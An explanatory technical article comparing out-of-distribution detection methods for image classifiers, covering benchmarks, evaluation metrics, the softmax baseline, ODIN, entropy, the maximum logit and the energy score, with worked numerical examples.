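# Energy scores, density estimates and likelihood ratios for out-of-distribution detection, compared with softmax baselines

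## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is a detector judged?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine learning model's training data. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID). OOD detection is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. A network trained on cats and dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and should reject it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a car that encounters a Chinese traffic sign when its sign detector was built for Europe.

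Most detectors reduce each input to a single number. The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier gives to its top class. The energy score combines all of the classifier's raw outputs instead. A density model needs no classifier. It learns how probable different images are, and a detector can then flag the improbable ones. A likelihood ratio compares the likelihoods that two density models assign to the same input. Density models can rate OOD images as more likely than ID ones, a well-known defect that *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls the likelihood paradox.

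### Score, threshold, decision

A detector consists of a score S(x), computed for each input x, and a threshold λ. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a widely used benchmark, uses a high score to mean "more OOD". Under this convention, the detector flags x if S(x) ≥ λ and otherwise accepts it and keeps the classifier's label. Many other scores are high for familiar inputs instead, and multiplying by −1 converts one kind into the other. An engineer can set the threshold without OOD data by scoring a held-out set of ID inputs and choosing the value that accepts 95% of them.

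Defining exactly what the detector should flag is harder. Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work, so they wrote one for distributions over pairs of an input and its label. A second distribution is OOD if, in effect, it does not overlap with the ID distribution. Formally, for any share of the second distribution's probability below 100%, some region must hold more than that share while the ID distribution has almost no probability there. Pictures of cars labelled "car" are OOD for a data set of animals because that pairing never occurs in it. The definition is strict, and it depends on labels, while the detector receives only the image.

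Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separate OOD detection from anomaly and outlier detection because a rare input can still come from the training distribution. An odd-looking cat from a sparse region of that distribution is an outlier but not OOD, since the distribution has not changed. Open-set recognition is nearly the same task as OOD detection. Traditionally, its benchmarks split one data set's classes into known and unknown, whereas OOD benchmarks take their OOD inputs from other data sets.

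### New classes and new appearances

Distributions can shift in two ways. In a semantic shift, some inputs come from classes that were absent from training, so every label the classifier can give them is wrong. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Formally, covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs p(x) while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays fixed. Papers often write semantic shift as a change in P(Y), the distribution of labels. This is slightly loose, because P(Y) also changes when dogs become more common than cats, whereas detection is concerned with labels that were absent from training.

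Most researchers want a detector to flag only semantic shift. A good classifier should still recognize a dog in a blurry photo, so the detector has no reason to reject it. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for settings such as medical imaging, where a cautious system may need to refuse anything that departs from its training data. In practice, detectors do not distinguish the two shifts well. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and resampled images of known classes to the ID side of an ImageNet test, most detectors lost more than ten percentage points of AUROC, the usual measure of how well a score separates ID from OOD inputs.

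A handful of image sets recur throughout this literature:

- **CIFAR-10**: 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- **CIFAR-100**: the same number and size of images, in 100 classes that do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10.
- **SVHN**: colour photographs of house numbers, also 32 × 32, with the ten digits as classes.
- **MNIST**: 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits.
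- **Fashion-MNIST**: greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, matched to MNIST in number and size.
- **Textures**: photographs of surface patterns, sorted by descriptions such as "striped".
- **ImageNet**: about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution than the CIFAR sets.

Experimenters train on one dataset and test against the others, after removing images with overlapping content. For the CIFAR-10 test, Zhang and colleagues dropped 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, because their content overlapped with CIFAR.

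Some of these pairings are much harder than others, hence the terms near-OOD and far-OOD. The first release of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD sets as differing from the ID data only by semantic shift, and far-OOD sets as also having an obvious covariate shift. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets are MNIST, SVHN, Textures and the scene collection Places365. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses these groups. CIFAR-100 is a particularly clean near-OOD test because both CIFAR sets come from one larger collection and differ in little besides their classes.

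The rule fails for ImageNet because, with 1,000 varied classes, it is unclear which new classes count as similar. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so "far" partly means "easy for existing detectors". *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead sorted data sets into near, mid and far by measuring the distances between them with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. SVHN was mid for CIFAR-10 but far for Tiny ImageNet. The boundary between near and far is a convention, so results labelled "far-OOD" in two papers may not be comparable.

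### From logits to bits per dimension

A classifier with K classes first produces K raw numbers, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

Here f_k is the logit of class k. With three classes and logits 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. These probabilities assume that one of the three classes is correct, so the formula assigns no probability to "none of these".

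A density model instead estimates the distribution of the inputs themselves. Any exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero, so the model assigns each input a density. The probability of a small region is roughly the density there times the region's volume, and a density can exceed one. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space, where densities are so extreme that researchers work with their logarithms. The log of an input's density under a model is called its log-likelihood. Some models compute it exactly, including normalizing flows, which transform a simple distribution into a complicated one through invertible steps. Variational autoencoders, which pass each image through a compressed code, give only a bound on it.

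Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a continuous model could assign unlimited density to those exact values. The usual remedy is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to each value. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) explains that the log-likelihood of the noisy data is then closely related to that of a proper discrete model, whose negative average log-likelihood, in base 2, equals the number of bits needed to compress the data without loss.

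Bits per dimension (BPD) puts this on a convenient scale:

$$\text{BPD} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

where D is the number of values in the input. Lower BPD means a more likely image. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reads the figure as the number of bits a compression scheme based on the model would spend on each colour value. At 3 BPD, a CIFAR-10 image would take 9,216 bits, against 24,576 for the raw pixels at 8 bits each. The scale makes enormous differences look small. A gap of 0.1 BPD between two CIFAR-sized images amounts to 307 bits, so the model assigns one of them a density about 10^92 times higher than the other.

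### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

Papers use "unsupervised" to mean either that a detector uses no examples of OOD data or that it uses no class labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) requires both conditions. Softmax and energy scores are unsupervised only in the first sense, because they are computed from the logits of a classifier trained on labeled images. A density model can be unsupervised in both senses, because it needs only unlabeled ID images.

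Even the first sense is imprecise. Many detectors have adjustable settings, and Zhang and colleagues point out that several earlier methods tuned theirs on the same OOD images used for the final test, which inflates the results. Their benchmark instead supplies a small OOD validation set whose classes do not appear in the test. Tuning this way still uses some OOD data, though far less than outlier exposure, which trains the detector on a large auxiliary set of OOD examples.

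Detectors trained without labels can also fail. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that if a model's training objective is statistically independent of the labels that define the ID classes, the compressed representation it learns carries no information about those labels. No score computed from that representation can then distinguish known classes from unknown ones. In their illustration, a network trained without labels on photographs of faces makes little use of eyebrows and mouths, so it misses unfamiliar facial expressions. Full independence is an extreme case, and label-free methods often do well on common benchmarks. Yang, Yu and Desell attribute this to the benchmarks, in which ID and OOD images come from different collections and differ in much besides their class. They propose a harder test that draws both groups from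 one data set by choosing at random which classes to hold out.

### Measuring a detector

For example, a detector might assign scores of 9, 8, 6 and 5 to four ID inputs and 7, 4, 3 and 2 to four OOD inputs, where a higher score means more in-distribution.

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counted as half (*Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, 2025). In the example, the ID inputs that score 9 and 8 each outscore all four OOD inputs, and those that score 6 and 5 each outscore three. The ID input therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

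FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so it measures performance at one threshold instead of all of them. With only four ID inputs, accepting 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold is 5. One of the four OOD inputs, which scores 7, is also accepted, so FPR95 is 25%.

The third measure, AUPR, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of inputs called positive that are positive, and recall is the share of all positives found. One common version ranks the inputs from most to least confident and averages the precision at each positive. With the example's ID inputs as positives, those precisions are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, which average 0.888.

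So far, ID has been the positive class. Many papers treat OOD as positive instead, which makes FPR95 the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, catching all four OOD inputs means flagging every input that scores 7 or lower, including the ID inputs at 6 and 5.

| Measure | ID as positive | OOD as positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
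| FPR95 | 25% | 50% |
| AUPR | 0.888 | 0.917 |

AUROC is the same whichever group is treated as positive because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) note in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged. AUPR also depends on how many inputs each group contains. If each OOD input in the example appeared ten times, AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but AUPR with ID as positive would drop from 0.888 to 0.63.

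Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in the literature, with some papers never saying which they used. The inconsistency has continued since their warning. In 2026, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* computes FPR95 with ID as the positive class, while *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for reinforcement learning, treats the anomalous class as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, names OOD as the positive class but measures FPR at the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID data. Readers comparing FPR95 across papers therefore have to check each paper's definition.

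A detector with a good AUROC can also perform poorly at the threshold used in practice. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a refinement of the softmax baseline, on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with one threshold that flagged 5% of ID images as OOD. At that threshold, ODIN accepted 4% of Tiny ImageNet images as ID but 51% of SVHN images, even though its AUROC on SVHN was 0.90. Benchmarks that choose a new threshold for each OOD set conceal this kind of failure, because a deployed system has one threshold, set before anyone knows which OOD inputs it will receive.

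The standard measures also don't reflect how rare OOD inputs may be in use. Suppose one input in a thousand is OOD and a detector has an FPR95 of 25%. Out of 10,000 inputs, it would catch seven or eight of the ten OOD ones and raise about 500 false alarms.

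## How does the softmax baseline detect unfamiliar inputs, and where does it fail?

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability a classifier assigns to its top class. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Using MSP as an OOD score requires no extra computation because the classifier already produces it. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this as a baseline in 2016, and researchers still compare new detectors against it. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant diseases, uses MSP as the reference point for every other method.

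### The original experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network with three fully connected layers of 256 neurons on MNIST, and a much larger convolutional network on each CIFAR dataset. They then gave these classifiers images from other sources, including photographs of 397 kinds of scene (SUN), handwritten characters (Omniglot), printed characters (notMNIST), and noise images in which every pixel is an independent random value.

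| ID set | OOD set | AUROC | Mean MSP on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 95% | 87% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |

In the last two columns, the MNIST classifier gave pure noise a mean confidence of 91%, yet MSP separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%. Both are possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and real digits usually scored higher than noise. The confidence score is useless here as a probability that the label is right, but with a threshold close to 1 it can still be used to tell noise from digits.

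MSP did worse when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. A model trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text had a mean confidence of 93% on words from blogs, and MSP detected those words with an AUROC of only 61%.

The same score also helps detect misclassified familiar inputs. It separated correctly from incorrectly classified test images with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. Simple scores based on the softmax probabilities still perform best on this task, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. This is unsurprising because the softmax estimates which known class is correct. Li and colleagues argue that this is a different question from whether the input is OOD.

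### Why MSP carries any information

*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) shows why the softmax, which has no option for "none of these", can be confident about an OOD input. Suppose an input has a 10% chance of being in-distribution and a 9% chance of being both in-distribution and a cat. Given that it is in-distribution, the probability of "cat" is 0.09/0.1, or 90%. The classifier is trained to estimate this conditional probability, so 90% can be the correct output even when the input is probably OOD.

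Something else must explain why MSP tends to be lower on OOD inputs. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point to two properties of trained networks. Ignoring a small constant, the logit of class k is

$$f_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

where z is the feature vector, w_k is the weight vector of class k and θ_k is the angle between them. High confidence requires a long feature vector that points towards one class.

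The first property is that the network acts as a filter. It learns features that tell its classes apart, and an unfamiliar image rarely contains those features in the usual combination. Its feature vector is therefore often shorter, or points between classes. To test this, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits reduced to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels and gave it about 134 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence contained digit-like strokes.

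The second property is that the class weight vectors have similar lengths and spread out evenly, which leaves room for low-confidence regions between them. The team froze these vectors in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network on three MNIST digits. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but only the evenly spread vectors and those learned during training gave a high AUROC with Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data. Classification accuracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well MSP will detect OOD inputs.

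### What the softmax discards

Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{f_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{f_k}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_k$$

The logits (4, 1, 0), (14, 11, 10) and (−6, −9, −10) all give a top probability of 0.94. If familiar images tend to produce higher logits overall, MSP does not reflect the difference. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives an example of two sets of logits that differ greatly in size but have the same top probability, 0.70.

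The probabilities must also sum to one, so evidence against one class raises the probabilities of the others. An image that looks nothing like a dog and only slightly like a cat can still receive a high probability of "cat". *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tests an alternative that gives each class its own yes-or-no output, so all the outputs can be low at once.

### Confidence far from the training data

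Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, t), between their layers. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such networks become arbitrarily confident as inputs move away from the origin in almost any direction. The proof has three steps.

1. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of active units, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so they divide the input space into finitely many regions, all of them convex.
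2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx moves outwards along a straight line. A line cannot re-enter a convex region it has left, so beyond some distance it stays in one region forever.
3. In that region, the logit of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where the vector v_k and the constant a_k no longer change. The top class k* then has probability

$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*} e^{-\alpha\langle v_{k^*}-v_l,\,x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

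As α grows, every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the probability approaches 1. With two classes and a logit gap of 0.5α, for example, confidence is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10. This holds unless two classes share the same vector v in the region, which would be very unusual in a trained network. Dividing the logits by a fixed number slows the rise in confidence but does not stop it.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, and Hein and colleagues therefore ran experiments too. They scaled up random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 for CIFAR-10, and then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the results. In a harsher test, they searched near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence. Mean confidence reached 100%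 and AUROC fell below 4% for all four image sets, although the images still looked like noise. Training the networks to be uncertain on such noise largely fixed this overconfidence, but it did not help with similar photographs, and AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 stayed at about 85%.

Pearce and colleagues argue that overconfidence is not the main problem on ordinary benchmarks. They trained a network on each of five image sets, used the other four as OOD data, and compared softmax scores with a density model fitted to the features. The density model gained 4.2 points of AUROC on average, which they attribute to inputs that land in overconfident regions or to ambiguity between the training classes. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points of lost AUROC to overlap, where OOD and ID images have the same features. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 2.0 and 17.5 points. This breakdown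 depends on the density model being accurate, since a better one would reduce the loss attributed to overlap. If they are right, no score computed from the final features can recover most of the loss, and the network has to learn more varied features. In their tests, networks pre-trained on ImageNet had almost no overlap, and MSP averaged 99.0%, though those tests paired very different subjects, such as satellite images and flowers.

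### Temperature scaling

Several variants of MSP use the logits differently and can give different results from MSP. Suppose, for example, that a classifier with the classes dog, cat and truck gives a dog photograph the logits 10, 8.8 and 0, and an unfamiliar image the logits 2, 0 and 0.

| Score | Dog photograph | Unfamiliar image | Which looks more familiar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.77 | 0.79 | Unfamiliar image |
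| MSP at temperature 10 | 0.44 | 0.38 | Dog |
| Entropy (lower is more familiar) | 0.54 | 0.67 | Dog |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 2 | Dog |

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, and values of T above 1 flatten the probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used it to calibrate networks, so that about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. They chose the T that maximized the likelihood of the correct labels on held-out ID images. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points without changing any predicted class.

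The method needs no OOD data, but its calibration holds only for ID inputs. It helps OOD detection only if it changes the order of the scores. It can do so with three or more classes, as in the table, but not with two, because MSP then depends only on the gap between the two logits. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) therefore reports results with and without scaling.

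### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, chose the temperature for detection instead, and added a second step. Their method, ODIN, works as follows:

1. Compute the top class's softmax probability S(x; T) with a very high temperature, T = 1000.
2. Find the direction in which changing each pixel would raise that probability, and move every pixel by a tiny amount ε in that direction.
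3. Run the altered image through the network and use its MSP, again at T = 1000, as the score.

At such a high temperature, with K classes, the score is approximately

$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K^2 T}\sum_i \left(f_{\max}(x) - f_i(x)\right)$$

so it ranks inputs by the average gap between the top logit and the others. Ordinary MSP depends mostly on the closest rivals. A dog photograph loses confidence because it resembles a cat, even though the network has firmly ruled out trucks. The average gap counts that as evidence of familiarity. *Revisiting Logit Distributions* warns that temperatures above 1 lose more information, but in ODIN's experiments high temperatures improved detection, with little further gain above about 100.

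The pixel change helps because it tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. The log of the score rises by roughly ε times the size of its gradient, and ID images tend to have larger gradients. The change requires a backward pass and a second forward pass for every image.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier, ODIN reduced FPR95 for cropped Tiny ImageNet images from the softmax baseline's 34.7% to 4.3%. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, it reduced FPR95 for resized Tiny ImageNet images only from 82.2% to 57.0%. When the CIFAR-100 classifier was given Gaussian noise, both methods accepted every noise image, and ODIN's AUROC was 40.5%, worse than guessing.

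ODIN originally needed OOD data to tune T and ε, which Liang and colleagues selected using 8,925 scene photographs that were not in the test sets. The choice of tuning set mattered little in most cases, and even noise images led to similar settings. Hsu and colleagues removed the need for OOD data by fixing T at 1000 and choosing the ε that most increases the scores of held-out ID images. This assumes that the same ε will raise OOD scores less.

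### Entropy and the maximum logit

Entropy measures how spread out all the class probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy of the softmax probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. It needs no tuning and uses every class's probability, whereas the maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses only the largest, but the benefit is small. In experiments by Pearce and colleagues, entropy averaged an AUROC of 88.4%, against 87.7% for MSP. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) found no significant advantage on ordinary, overconfident networks, where the top probability already determines most of the entropy. In *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), entropy reached 88.4% and MSP 88.2% on standard CIFAR-10 classifiers with SVHN as the OOD set, while retraining the same network from a different random start typically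 moved the entropy result by more than three points. Like MSP, entropy doesn't change when all the logits rise or fall by the same amount, because it is calculated from the same probabilities.

The maximum logit score is the classifier's largest raw output, taken before the softmax. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for classifiers with hundreds of classes. ImageNet contains many similar dog breeds, so a clear photograph of a dog may have its probability divided among several of them. MSP then flags a familiar image because its exact breed is hard to determine, but the largest logit can remain high. Like entropy, the maximum logit requires no tuning and no OOD examples.

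The change made little difference on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, where average AUROC rose from 90.08% to 90.22%. It rose from 85.2% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365. But much of the Places365 gain came from artificial images. AUROC rose from 72% to 98% on computer-generated blobs, but only from 61% to 64% on photographs of unfamiliar scenes. On ImageNet, AUROC for one kind of noise fell from 89% to 79%.

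The maximum logit and the energy score both keep the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Standard training does not directly control this level, because the usual loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, and adding a constant to every logit leaves those unchanged. Researchers therefore have to test, for each network, whether the level separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

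## What does the energy score measure, and is it a density estimate?

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score as a replacement for MSP that works on any trained classifier. They argued that the score follows the probability density of the inputs, so a high energy means an image is improbable. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, although it tends to lower the energy of the training images.

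### Deriving the score

An energy-based model gives every possible state a number, its energy, and treats states with low energy as more probable. The Gibbs distribution, which comes from statistical physics, turns these energies into probabilities. For an image x with label y, it is

$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/T}}{Z}$$

where T is a temperature. The constant Z adds up the numerator over all labels and all possible images, so that the total probability is one.

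A classifier produces logits instead of energies, so the derivation begins by defining the energy of an image and a label as minus the logit, E(x, y) = −f_y(x). Summing over the labels then gives a density for the image alone:

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_{i} e^{f_i(x)/T}}{Z}$$

Taking logs and multiplying by −T gives

$$-T\log p(x) = \underbrace{-T\log\sum_{i} e^{f_i(x)/T}}_{E(x)} + T\log Z$$

The term E(x) is the energy score, which physicists call the Helmholtz free energy. Z is infeasible to compute for images, but it is the same for every image, so leaving it out does not change how the score ranks them. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) derive the score this way in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

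Liu and colleagues reach the same formula from p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. Their argument is weak because the label probabilities depend only on differences between the energies of the labels, so E(x, y) = −f_y(x) is one of many definitions that reproduce the softmax. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) states the result more carefully, proving that the energy is a linear function of the negative log-likelihood under the "model-implied" density. This proof does not establish whether that density resembles the real distribution of images.

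### How energy differs from softmax confidence

At T = 1, the two scores are linked by an identity:

$$\log \text{MSP}(x) = E(x) + f_{\max}(x)$$

Familiar images tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit. The logarithm of MSP is the sum of the two, so much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images cancels, which is why Liu and colleagues call MSP a biased score.

For example, the logits (10, 2, 1) and (4, −4, −5) differ by 6 in every position. Their softmax probabilities are identical, with a top value of 0.9995, but their energies are about −10 and −4. In a similar example with real images from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 test image a confidence of 1.00 and an SVHN house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

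The scores also treat the runner-up classes in opposite ways. Let

$$R(x) = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq \max} e^{f_j(x)-f_{\max}(x)}\Big)$$

R is close to zero when one class is far ahead and grows when others come close. The identity then splits into two parts:

$$-E(x) = f_{\max}(x) + R(x), \qquad \log\text{MSP}(x) = -R(x)$$

A strong runner-up logit lowers both energy and MSP, which makes an image more familiar by energy but less familiar by MSP. The dog photograph from the previous section, with logits 10, 8.8 and 0, resembles a cat, so its R is 0.26. This lowers its MSP to 0.77 and its energy slightly, to −10.26. The unfamiliar image with logits 2, 0 and 0 has an energy of −2.24 and an MSP of 0.79, so only energy correctly ranks the dog photograph as more familiar.

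R cannot exceed the log of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes. On CIFAR-10, the energy score is therefore within 2.3 of the negative of the maximum logit, and the two scores often rank images similarly. The better sign for R, the runner-up term, varies by network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), MSP did best on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3, and the maximum logit, which omits R, on a Swin Transformer.

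### The 2020 experiments

Liu and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on six OOD sets. Three of these, iSUN and two versions of LSUN, were new to this comparison. All three contain photographs of scenes, and the LSUN images were either cropped or resized to 32 × 32 pixels.

| OOD set | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
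|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.03% | 33.68% | 89.83% | 92.62% |
| Places365 | 59.48% | 40.14% | 88.20% | 89.89% |
| Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 88.50% | 85.22% |
| SVHN | 48.49% | 35.59% | 91.89% | 90.96% |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80% | 8.26% | 95.65% | 98.35% |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15% | 27.58% | 91.37% | 94.24% |
| Average | 51.04% | 33.01% | 90.90% | 91.88% |

The paper's headline result is a reduction of 18 percentage points in average FPR95, but average AUROC rose by only one point and average AUPR fell from 97.92% to 97.83%. AUROC also fell on two of the datasets, SVHN and Textures. On Textures, energy accepted fewer OOD images than MSP at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, but more at some stricter thresholds. Some texture images therefore had lower energies than many CIFAR-10 images.

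The gain was smaller with CIFAR-100 as the ID set. Average FPR95 fell from 80.41% to 73.60%, and AUROC rose from 75.53% to 79.56%. About three quarters of the improvement in FPR95 came from cropped LSUN, where it fell from 66.54% to 35.32%. Across the other five sets, FPR95 fell by about two points on average, and energy did slightly worse than MSP on SVHN. With SVHN as the ID set, FPR95 fell from 22.52% to 13.83%.

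ODIN came close to energy on both CIFAR sets, with an average FPR95 of 35.71% on CIFAR-10 and 74.64% on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class. It had a higher AUROC than energy on CIFAR-10 and was clearly better on CIFAR-100, where its FPR95 was 54.04%. However, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score both have settings to tune, while energy has none once T is fixed.

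Liu and colleagues also varied T from 1 to 1000 and found that FPR95 rose as T increased, so they recommend T = 1. ODIN benefits from high temperatures, so this may seem surprising. The reason becomes clear from what happens to the energy when T is very large:

$$-E(x) \approx T\log K + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} f_i(x)$$

The first term is the same for every image, so at high temperature the energy score ranks images by their average logit, and the top logit counts no more than any other. ODIN at high temperature instead uses the gap between the top logit and the average.

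### Does low energy mean high density?

A classifier's training loss does not determine its energies. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function c(x) to every logit leaves the loss unchanged for every image, whatever the function is. The predictions also stay the same, but the energy becomes E(x) − c(x).

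For any density q(x) over images, setting c(x) = E(x) + log q(x) makes the new energy −log q(x), so the density implied by the altered classifier is exactly q. For example, q could be the true distribution of the training images or a distribution concentrated on television static. The two resulting classifiers would have the same accuracy and loss, but their energy scores would rank images very differently. Networks can be altered like this in practice. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) modified an ImageNet classifier so that heatmaps computed from its logits were badly distorted, while those computed from its softmax outputs did not change.

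Nobody adds such a function on purpose, so the practical question is what ordinary training does to the energy. At T = 1, the loss for an image with true label y is

$$-\log p_y = E(x,y) - E(x)$$

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the true label, E(x, y), and that E(x) mostly follows because the true label dominates the sum. But E(x) has a minus sign in front of it, so raising it would also reduce the loss. A small gradient step shows which effect is stronger. A step of size η adds η(1 − p_y) to the true class's logit and subtracts ηp_j from the logit of every other class j. The energy then changes by about

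$$\Delta E \approx -\eta\Big(p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

Suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, whose squares sum to 0.46. The energy falls by 0.14η if the top class is correct, rises by 0.16η if the second is correct, and rises by 0.36η if the third is correct. If the three classes were correct 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, as the classifier predicted, the rises and falls would cancel exactly. Modern networks classify nearly all their training data correctly, so training usually lowers the energy of ID images.

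This supports the energy score as a detector, but it does not make the energy a density. A density must sum to one over all images, so making some images more likely makes others less likely. The classifier's loss has no such constraint. It is computed only on ID images, and no term in it raises the energy of other images. The network uses the same weights for every image, so a training step that lowers the energy of a dog photograph may also lower the energy of a photograph of an unfamiliar animal.

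Another way to write the energy at T = 1 separates what the loss controls from what it does not:

$$-E(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x)$$

The second term depends only on the softmax probabilities. The first is the average logit, which the loss does not push up or down because the changes to the logits in a gradient step sum to zero. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that training therefore does not encourage shifts in the logits to relate to image features.

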